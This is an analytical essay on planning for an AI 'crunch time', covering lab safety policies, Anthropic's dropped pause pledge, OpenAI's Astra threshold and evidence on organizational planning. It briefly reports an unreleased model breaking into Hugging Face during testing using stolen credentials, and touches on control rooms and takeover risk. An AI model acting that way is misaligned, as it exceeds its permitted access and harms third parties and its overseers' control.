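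A playbook goes further than a scenario analysis by setting out what an organization will do in each crisis. A developer's playbook might put the security of its models ahead of release dates and name the people who can stop a training run. Making these decisions in advance saves time during the crisis. If crunch time lasts three months and the leaders need six weeks to agree on their priorities, reaching agreement will take up about half of it. Hadshar likes the idea of "plans in drawers" for various high-impact events.

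Buhl considered playbooks but preferred scenario analysis. She thought it was hard to predict crises and useful responses far enough ahead, and hard to get the people in charge to use somebody else's plan. She also considered a reserve team for emergencies, but found it difficult to say what should trigger a call-up. ALERT, an earlier project of this type, looked for a founder in 2022 but never launched.

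Cotra's proposals for AI companies cover one large item in such a playbook, the use of AI for safety work. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025, she pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all planned to rely more on AI for this work as it improved. According to Rob Wiblin's summary of the interview, she wants society to have a plan for redirecting AI labour towards the problems AI creates, along with early warning systems and transparency rules for companies. The difficulty is deciding how far to trust the AI's work, because checking everything would slow the work down, but people who stop checking may give AI systems the power to take over.

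80,000 Hours noted that no company had committed to redirecting a specific amount of its AI labour. Without a number, a company could put 5% of its AI labour into safety and still say it was following its plan. But a number chosen years ahead could be wrong, for instance if the most urgent safety work turned out to need people or computing power more than AI labour.

Some people in AI safety want a shared plan for the whole field, because the field can fail even if each team succeeds at its own task. For example, if researchers found a reliable way to control very capable AI, somebody would still have to persuade or force every developer to use it, and each group might assume that another was working on that. A shared plan would expose such gaps and show funders where money is short. Its supporters want people to keep revising it, and they ask critics who find a flaw to propose something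 better.

If AI safety organizations share one plan, a mistaken assumption in it would mislead all of them at once, whereas groups that plan separately at least make different mistakes. The organizations also can't make companies or governments follow the plan. For example, the recent *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, would replace the race between developers with roughly a decade of slower, transparent development, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). It could work only if the developers agreed to slow down or governments made them.

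**Published company plans.** In 2022 OpenAI published its approach to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) disagreed with the approach but praised OpenAI for stating it, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too. They wanted companies to write down their crucial assumptions in one place, so that staff could spot contradictions and see what else had to change when an assumption failed. They didn't expect events to follow any plan. The plans could branch where a company expected to learn more later, and could leave sensitive details vague.

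Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had a plan. A commenter doubted this, because a company's leaders can think hard about strategy without agreeing on a written version. Publishing a plan can also make it harder for a company to change its mind, because outsiders may rely on the plan. MIRI's challenge didn't discuss this drawback.

### Why not wait for better information?

A common objection to planning ahead is that planners will know more later. *Slowing AI*, a forum post on crunch time, suggests that near the end, more powerful models may help with safety research, researchers may have a clearer idea of what the critical models look like, and governments may be more aware of the risks. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument about laws. He wrote that legislating ahead of time would probably have created pointless requirements while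 missing the most important risks, so Anthropic supported transparency rules first.

This is a good reason to leave many decisions open, but a weaker reason to put off preparation. An organization can't hire an experienced team or win a government's trust in the week it needs them. As the forum post points out, some of the extra clarity also comes only if people recognize that the end is near.

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that waiting to be certain when transformative AI will arrive won't work. The uncertainty will probably last until it arrives, and by then only the bluntest responses will be left. His own estimate has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. He also calculates that Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24%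 later. Planning only for the next term, the most likely of these periods, would ignore the other 65%.

Ord wants governments and academics to do more to prepare for an early arrival of transformative AI, but he worries that AI safety professionals may be betting on one when they should only be hedging against it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that needs five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its expected value. If founding an organization would achieve two units of good after five years, and a quick research project would achieve one unit this year, the organization is still worth more, at 1.6 units on average. But safety research is probably more neglected now than it will be later. If that makes this year's work count one and a half times as much, the two options are almost equal.

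The further away crunch time is, the less a plan should depend on the details of today's world. By 2035, the leading companies, the governments and the kind of AI may all be different. A playbook that assigns tasks to named officials would be out of date by then, but a trained group of researchers could still be useful.

### What triggers what in the laboratories' plans

The best-known written plans at AI laboratories consist largely of rules that link a dangerous capability to a required response. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later. Both companies adopted these rules voluntarily and have revised them several times.

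| Plan | Trigger | Required response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, original policy | Models advance faster than the company can put the necessary safety measures in place | Temporarily pause training of more powerful models |
| Anthropic, 2025 | A model could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher | Add security protections before release |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | The company sees or expects research progress at twice the reference pace | Take additional safety measures |
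| OpenAI, "High" capability | A model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Put adequate safeguards in place before release |
| OpenAI, "Critical" capability | A model could open up new routes to severe harm | Put adequate safeguards in place during development too |

The OpenAI rules come from the company's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported that Anthropic's 2025 rule also covered models that could help a state with moderate resources develop chemical or biological weapons.

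These plans partly solve Hadshar's problem of recognition, because they specify in advance what a company should look for. But the company writes the rules, tests its own models and decides whether they have crossed a threshold. It can also change a rule before the rule applies. So to find out whether a plan affected a decision, we have to check whether the company wrote the rule before it made the decision.

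### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy on 24 February 2026 and removed the pledge to pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

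Anthropic changed the plan first, and it had done something similar on a smaller scale before. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a 2023 promise to define its fourth safety level, including tests for warning signs, before any model reached the third. Anthropic revised this approach in 2024. When it released its first level-three model in May 2025, it had outlined the capabilities that would call for level four but hadn't published the detailed tests.

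Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited Anthropic with announcing the change in advance but said people had relied on the old promises. He thought breaking them would make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thought the specific commitments had been a mistake and that aspirational goals would work better. Both can be right, because a rule from 2023 may be a bad one for 2026, and someone who took a job at Anthropic because of that rule still loses something when it is dropped.

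Mowshowitz called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". A company can use a plan of action to organize its own work and revise it as it learns more. To reassure outsiders or persuade competitors to slow down too, it needs commitments it will keep even when they are inconvenient.

Anthropic has carried out parts of the new plan. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals. In February it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that would find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says the company finished on 6 October. This was a research goal within Anthropic's control and didn't require it to stop anything while competitors continued, so meeting it is weak evidence about how the company would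 treat a promise that was harder to keep.

The rule on AI research, by contrast, was revised before it took effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, lists a revised threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), which relays a report by Gizmodo, the company told the US financial regulator on 2 November that it might be approaching its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress, and by 10 November it was treating the threshold as reached. The measures the plan called for included closer monitoring and stronger security. Playtech suggests that Anthropic had reassessed its risks and had not necessarily made a technical discovery. If so, a company can move from "approaching" to "reached" in eight days with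 little change in its models, which makes it hard to say when a crunch time of the sort Cotra describes began.

### OpenAI's threshold and the rules it wrote after the breach

The clearest case of a written plan shaping a decision is OpenAI's treatment of its model GPT-6 Astra. Under the plan, a model's cybersecurity capability is "Critical" if it can find unknown weaknesses in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused all work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI did this on the basis of a preliminary result, before it had classified the model. On 1 September it announced that Astra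 had crossed the threshold, and two days later it began a limited release.

The framework probably wasn't the only cause of OpenAI's August decision. A few weeks earlier, another of the company's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face during testing, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. That embarrassment might have led OpenAI to restrict a model as capable as Astra even without a framework. The threshold did at least specify which capability to test for, and it required safeguards for a model's development as well as its release.

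That breach also exposed a gap in the plan. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI hadn't yet classified any model as Critical. The model that caused the damage was still being tested. OpenAI admitted that its safety assumptions hadn't been strong enough, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

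In August OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company paused one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said staff couldn't proceed with the affected work for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, which OpenAI wrote after the event.

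Another incident soon followed, on 20 September, when a configuration error gave a model in training limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company has since described a "control room" that can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. This is a playbook in Buhl's sense, though OpenAI had to learn from real emergencies what it should contain.

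OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, sets out the revised approach. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal use in which a model has tools. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI also says it has held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Rules that a company writes after one incident can therefore still shape its later decisions, though they may be less suited to the next incident.

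### Anthropic pauses without the pledge

On 30 November, nine months after it dropped its pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company would use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and build computing systems that better protect its models from theft. Amodei said no security or safety problem had caused the delay. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones.

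The 2023 pledge can't have caused this pause, because it no longer existed. Earlier in November, Anthropic had declared a threshold reached, which may have contributed, since both the threshold and the 14-day wait concern AI that speeds up AI research. But Amodei presented the pause as a voluntary precaution. Critics had expected the February rewrite to leave little that would interfere with the company's business. The pause is evidence against that, since Amodei himself called it costly. It doesn't show that the pledge was unnecessary, because a binding rule might have made Anthropic pause earlier or for longer.

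Anthropic may extend the delay if it hasn't made enough progress on security and alignment by January, according to Adevărul's *Anthropic amână dezvoltarea următorului model AI și cere reguli mai stricte* (2026). Amodei still opposes a general halt to AI development because he thinks AI can be built safely, but he added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). The original policy tied a pause to whether safety measures had kept up with the models, whereas under Amodei's statement the company would stop only if its leaders no longer believed they could build AI safely.

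## Which findings carry over to AI safety organizations and laboratories

None of the studies described so far covered AI safety organizations or AI laboratories, so applying the results to them requires judging how much the differences matter. A reasonable starting figure is 0.25, the correlation between formal planning and goal achievement that George, Walker and Monster's regression predicts for studies with several data sources. Some of that correlation probably comes from good managers rather than planning. The table shows how four differences change the expected benefit.

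| Difference from the studies | Small AI safety nonprofit | AI laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome that matters | Raises it for stated goals, leaves it open for AI risk | Lowers it for profit, leaves it open for safety |
| Size and age | Lowers it | Size raises it, youth lowers it |
| Speed of change | Raises it for studying users and partners, lowers it for forecasting AI | The same |
| Kind of planning | Leaves it open | Leaves it open, but less so for rules in regular use |

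### Small nonprofits

Planning correlates more strongly with goal achievement than with profit, which should favour nonprofits. This finding is harder to apply to a group that wants to make transformative AI safer, because the group can't observe how much risk it has removed in the way a town council can see whether a planned school has been built. It can only observe whether it has met nearer goals, such as finishing three evaluations of new models.

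Suppose planning correlates at 0.25 with finishing the planned work, and finishing the work correlates at 0.3 (an invented figure) with reducing risk. If planning affects risk in no other way, it correlates with reducing risk at only 0.075. About 52 of every 100 groups above the median in planning would then be above the median in reducing risk. The second correlation depends on whether groups choose the right evaluations, because a group that chose the wrong ones could still finish them all on time.

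Research on nonprofits does little to fill this gap. *Research on strategic management in nonprofit organizations* (Stone, Bigelow and Crittenden, 1999) reviewed studies from 1977 onwards and concluded that links between strategy and performance "have yet to be made". *Nonprofit Strategic Management Revisited* (Miller, 2018) reviewed 58 articles from 1998 to 2015. Nineteen dealt with how nonprofits form their strategies, and only two of those directly tested whether forming a strategy improves performance.

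Courtney, Marnoch and Williamson found that housing associations that used strategy formulation did better on growth, efficiency and customer service, among other measures. But Crittenden and three colleagues found little connection between planning and how well nonprofits obtained resources, although managers believed that planning had helped in other ways. Miller's framework defines performance as obtaining resources. An AI safety group needs money too, but it could raise plenty with an impressive plan and still do little for safety.

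The study with organizations closest in size to AI safety organizations is Griggs's *Strategic Planning System Characteristics and Organisational Effectiveness in Australian Small-Scale Firms*. It surveyed 588 organizations that serve people with disabilities in Victoria and Tasmania, and 137 replied. About 73% of them had 30 people or fewer. Planning had a correlation of 0.27 with how far the organizations met their objectives, but only 0.09 with their overall effectiveness, which was not statistically significant.

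The same respondents rated both planning and results, and in over half of the organizations only one manager replied. If common-source bias is as large here as the average Podsakoff and colleagues found in other research, the estimate of 0.27 would fall to about 0.17. The measure of objectives also included improved management development, which planning might produce without helping clients. The result therefore supports a modest benefit for stated goals but provides little evidence about wider ones.

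Griggs's results for the separate components of planning are more useful to a small group than the result for planning overall. Attention to the outside world, integration between functions and the involvement of key people each correlated with meeting objectives at 0.24 to 0.29. The correlations for the use of planning techniques (0.09) and attention to internal matters (0.10) were not significant. A small group with one day for planning would probably do better to discuss what its partners need and who will do what than to fill in a strengths-and-weaknesses matrix.

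*Time to raise the bar on nonprofit strategic planning and implementation* reports a much more favourable figure from a survey of 507 nonprofits. Of the organizations that rated themselves most successful, 93% credited their strategic planning. This figure alone doesn't show that planning is related to success, because the unsuccessful organizations may have planned in the same way just as often.

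Small size probably lowers the expected benefit, since Hamann and colleagues found a stronger relation between planning and performance in larger organizations. Griggs claims support for this among nonprofits, but his evidence is a correlation of 0.15 between size and planning, which was not significant at the 5% level. Even a strong correlation would show only that larger nonprofits plan more, not that they benefit more from planning. To test that, he would have had to compare the relation between planning and results in small and large organizations.

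Nonprofits don't adopt plans at random, so selection is a problem here too. *Internal and External Determinants of Formal Plans in the Nonprofit Sector* examines why formal planning became so common, using interviews with the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. Miller lists demands from funders among the reasons nonprofits plan. If funders require plans and then support the organizations that comply, those organizations will grow, and a researcher may credit the growth to better strategy.

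Young organizations can also expect less benefit from planning, because it helped established small firms more than new ones. The speed of change has a mixed effect. If a young AI safety group resembles the new high-technology ventures, it would gain more from asking laboratories and governments which evaluations they would use than from forecasting next year's models.

### What the team studies add

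A small nonprofit may resemble a team more than a company. In *Planning and performance in teams*, Konradt, Nath and Oldeweme pooled 33 samples with averages of about 57 teams per sample and four members per team. They found a correlation of 0.31 between planning and performance, which is higher than most figures for organizations, partly because they corrected it for measurement error.

They also calculated each study's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. The median was only 0.42. Studies with power above 0.5 had an average correlation of 0.40, and the rest averaged 0.16, so they argued that low-powered studies had lowered the average and that 0.31 was a conservative estimate.

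That argument is probably circular. Power was calculated after the fact, apparently from the correlation each study had observed. A study that finds a large correlation then gets a higher power score than one that finds a small correlation, even if both had the same number of teams. Some studies scored 0.05, the lowest possible score, which requires an observed correlation of about zero. Sorting studies by this score largely sorts them by result, so the 0.40 gives no reason to think the true average is above 0.31.

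The relation also varied a lot. Konradt and colleagues' estimates put the standard deviation of the true effects at about 0.22. If these effects are normally distributed around a mean of 0.31, about one in thirteen is negative. Konradt and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all of them are positive, because a search for a separate group of studies without a benefit found only four correlations. In one study they cite, planning during the work helped teams at first, but too much of it later hurt them.

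Two of their results suggest a smaller benefit for crunch-time work. They found a weaker relation for closely linked tasks and for teams whose members had more specialized skills. A team of a biologist, a security expert and two engineers who can't finish a test without each other has both features. However, none of the studies covered highly specialized teams, so the result for such a team is a guess based on less specialized ones.

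### Preparing for something that may not happen

Nearly all of this research measures routine planning in ordinary years. Crunch-time plans set out what to do if a particular kind of event occurs, so these studies could easily miss the value of such plans.

Suppose a company can spend $20,000 to prepare for the bankruptcy of its main supplier, which has a 5% chance of happening in any year. The bankruptcy would cost an unprepared company $1 million and a prepared one $300,000. Preparing saves $35,000 a year on average, so it is worth the money. But in a sample of 20 such companies, there is a 36% chance that no main supplier fails that year, and preparing would then look like a waste. Crunch time is even harder to study because it would affect the whole field at once, so until it comes, researchers can observe only what organizations spend on preparing.

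Konradt and colleagues explain that team researchers distinguish three kinds of planning. Deliberate planning sets out the actions in advance, contingency planning prepares alternatives in case conditions change, and reactive adjustment changes the plan during the work. Konradt and colleagues' analysis found no clear difference between planning before the work and planning during it. It gave no separate estimate for contingency planning, the kind that matters most here.

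Conditional plans also get less practice, which matters if the benefit that Brews and Hunt found after four years came from learning. A group learns nothing from a crunch-time plan that it writes and then leaves unused. Simulation exercises could provide some of the missing practice, though none of the planning studies tested whether they do.

### Laboratories

A large laboratory may gain more from planning than a small nonprofit because it has more to coordinate. If its safety, security, computing and product teams must all finish work before a release, a shared plan can keep three of them from waiting for the fourth. Capon and colleagues also give some reason to expect this, since they found a small but lasting relation between planning and performance among Fortune 500 manufacturers. But those companies made physical products, and a laboratory may have reached a similar size with only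 a few years of practice at planning.

The outcome is harder to transfer than the size, because a laboratory has other goals besides safety. Better planning may help it launch products on schedule as well as test them, and the planning studies give no reason to expect safety to benefit more. If launching and testing require the same engineers, better planning could even help the laboratory carry out a decision to favour the launch.

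Safety also depends on rare events, which yearly performance averages describe poorly. Suppose a plan cuts a laboratory's yearly chance of a major incident from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 2,300 laboratory-years with the plan and as many without it. No such sample will exist in time to help, so laboratories will have to rely on near misses, exercises and reasoning about how an incident would unfold.

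Routine and conditional planning differ less for laboratories in one respect. A rule that requires safeguards for models with a dangerous capability applies to every new model the company tests, so staff use it repeatedly and can find its faults. This makes it more like an annual plan than a contingency plan that sits unused. The rule still helps only if the company follows it when doing so becomes expensive, and most planning studies never checked whether companies carried out their plans.

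### A plan for the whole field

A shared plan for AI safety would cover many organizations with a common goal. George, Walker and Monster looked for studies of planning across groups of this kind, such as public-private partnerships and community initiatives, and found none. They therefore could not test some critics' prediction that planning would work poorly in such groups, where disagreement about its value is sharpest.

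Coordination can in principle help a lot. If ten organizations each choose one of ten equally important tasks at random, on average between three and four tasks will have nobody working on them. A plan that gives each organization a different task would cover all ten. A company can enforce such a plan through budgets and job descriptions, but nobody has that authority over a field of independent organizations.

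If only five of the ten organizations follow the plan and the rest still choose at random, about three tasks stay uncovered, and the field gets only about a sixth of the benefit of full compliance. Publishing the list would help if the other five consulted it before choosing. Planners therefore need evidence on how to get independent organizations to consult a plan and keep to it, which studies of single companies can't provide.

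Wider participation might increase compliance, but George, Walker and Monster cite research by Rebecca Hendrick showing that involving more stakeholders also makes planning more complex. They suggest that how stakeholders take part may matter more than how many do. For a field-wide plan, ten organizations that each commit to one task may be more useful than fifty that comment on a draft.

### Does an average help one organization decide?

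So far this comparison has treated the average correlation as a figure to adjust for local conditions. *Unique Strategies and Average Treatment Effects* challenges that whole approach. Strategy researchers usually estimate an equation such as

performance = α + β × strategy + ε,

where β is the average effect of a choice and ε is everything else. A minister who subsidizes education for a million students can rely on β, because gains for most will outweigh losses for some. A company's strategist needs βᵢ, the effect in one particular company. Strategic decisions often come only once, and their results depend on the company's other choices. The strategist can't spread the risk over a thousand companies.

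More data doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a choice has an effect of 0.4 in three companies and −0.1 in two. The average effect is 0.2, with a standard error of 0.12. With 500,000 companies in the same proportions, the standard error falls to 0.0003, but the choice still harms 40% of them.

The real example in *Unique Strategies* is whether founders should name a company after themselves. In a study of European firms by Belenzon and colleagues, return on assets was about three percentage points higher at firms named after their founders. *Unique Strategies* estimates the effect separately for each of 916,642 firms, and 39% of the estimates are negative. The firms' recorded characteristics predict only about 4% of the variation between the estimates, so a founder can't tell whether to expect a positive or negative effect.

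The 39% may overstate how many firms the choice would harm. Nobody observes the same firm under two names, so the method estimates each firm's effect from other firms with similar recorded characteristics. Those characteristics should then predict the estimates fairly well, but a simple regression on them explains little of the spread. This suggests that the pattern is very complicated or that much of the spread is random error. The five-company example doesn't depend on such data, and its logic is sound.

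The average effect is still the best starting estimate for an organization with no evidence about its own case. Suppose planning raises performance by 0.10 standard deviations on average, after a discount for selection, and that the true effect varies between organizations with a standard deviation of 0.18. Planning would then harm about 29% of organizations, but one that can't tell whether it is among them should still expect a gain of 0.10 standard deviations.

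The better the local evidence, the more it should change that estimate. Suppose the managers' own experience suggests that planning lowers their organization's performance by 0.20. If that impression has a standard error of 0.36, twice the spread between organizations, it should get a fifth of the weight, and the combined estimate is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × (−0.20) = 0.04. They should then keep planning if it takes few resources. If the standard error is only 0.09, the impression should get four fifths of the weight, the combined estimate is −0.14, and they should stop. The objection and the reply are therefore compatible, because the average matters less as a manager learns more about the organization.

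This calculation assumes that the organization is effectively a random member of the population studied. An AI safety group preparing for an unprecedented event may not be, in which case the average should count for less. It is hard to say how much less, and the managers of most disappointing companies would also say that their companies were different.

How much the objection matters also depends on the decision. *Unique Strategies* concedes that averages can be useful for routine decisions that recur across many firms. Holding a quarterly planning meeting is close to that kind of decision, and a group can try it for a year and stop. The objection applies to choices like spending all of a group's savings because crunch time seems to have begun, for which an average from paint makers and town councils is almost worthless. The article also recommends research on procedures that help managers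 build and test a theory of their own business, and cites the randomized trials of the scientific approach with approval.

A funder can rely on average effects more than any single group it supports can. If it pays for planning help at 40 nonprofits, gains at some can offset losses at others. This offsetting works less well for crunch-time plans, because all 40 would face the same event and might have misjudged it in the same way.

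### An evaluation group of 25 people

A hypothetical three-year-old nonprofit has 25 staff who test AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its director can commission a detailed two-year plan, write a short plan and revise it every quarter, or continue without a plan. The staff work about 2,300 person-weeks in two years.

The detailed plan would take six senior people five weeks each, or 30 person-weeks. The short plan would take everyone two days for the first version and half a day for each of seven revisions, or about 28 person-weeks. Either plan would take a little over 1% of the group's time, so time is little reason to choose one over the other.

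**No plan.** Five people form ten pairs and can keep one another informed over lunch, but 25 people form 300 pairs, so two teams could build the same test without noticing. The two estimates of the productivity gain from planning in British firms of this size are about 7% and zero. A 7% gain would easily justify the time spent planning, but with no gain, the organization would waste about a week per person over the two years. On average, the evidence somewhat favors having some plan, but a director who knows that the staff already agree on their priorities could reasonably go without one.

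A detailed two-year plan could go out of date quickly. If 15% of the remaining planned evaluations stopped being worth doing each quarter, because models had changed or somebody else had done them, 52% of the original list would still be useful after a year and 27% after two years. The findings on new ventures and uncertain technology also count against forecasting that far ahead. But some work takes a long time however the models change. Recruiting a virologist or negotiating access to an unreleased model might take nine months, and a group that looks only one quarter ahead would start too late.

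**A short plan revised quarterly** fits more of the evidence than the other options, and it is close to what Brews and Hunt recommended, as did Brinckmann and colleagues. The director could keep a separate list of the few commitments that take longer than a quarter. However, no study in this literature randomly assigned organizations to long fixed plans or short revised ones, so this preference is inferred from studies of other questions.

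How the group runs its meetings may matter as much as how often it meets. Konradt and colleagues' results favoured the quality of planning over the quantity. They cite work on common faults in team planning, such as discussing what everybody already knows and letting a few people do most of the talking. The director could ask each of the 25 staff to write down beforehand one thing they know that would change the plan, then spend the half day discussing those notes.

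The research doesn't show how much staff time to set aside for a crunch period. Suppose the director wants to keep three people free for two years to test a dangerous model at short notice. The group then gives up six person-years of ordinary work. If the chance of needing the reserve in that time is one in five, having it available must be worth at least 30 person-years of ordinary work when it is needed. If the three can do interruptible work worth two thirds of their usual output, the group gives up only two person-years and the threshold falls to ten. The director has to estimate both the probability and the value of a fast test, and reasonable people could differ on either by a factor of three.

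The group can start collecting evidence about its own planning in the first quarter. Before each revision, somebody could record what the team leaders would do without a plan, and afterwards note which of those choices changed and why. After a year the director would have four records. If the plan had changed only two minor choices, the group could cut the half-day meeting to an hour. If it had twice stopped two teams from building the same test, planning would already have saved more time than it took.
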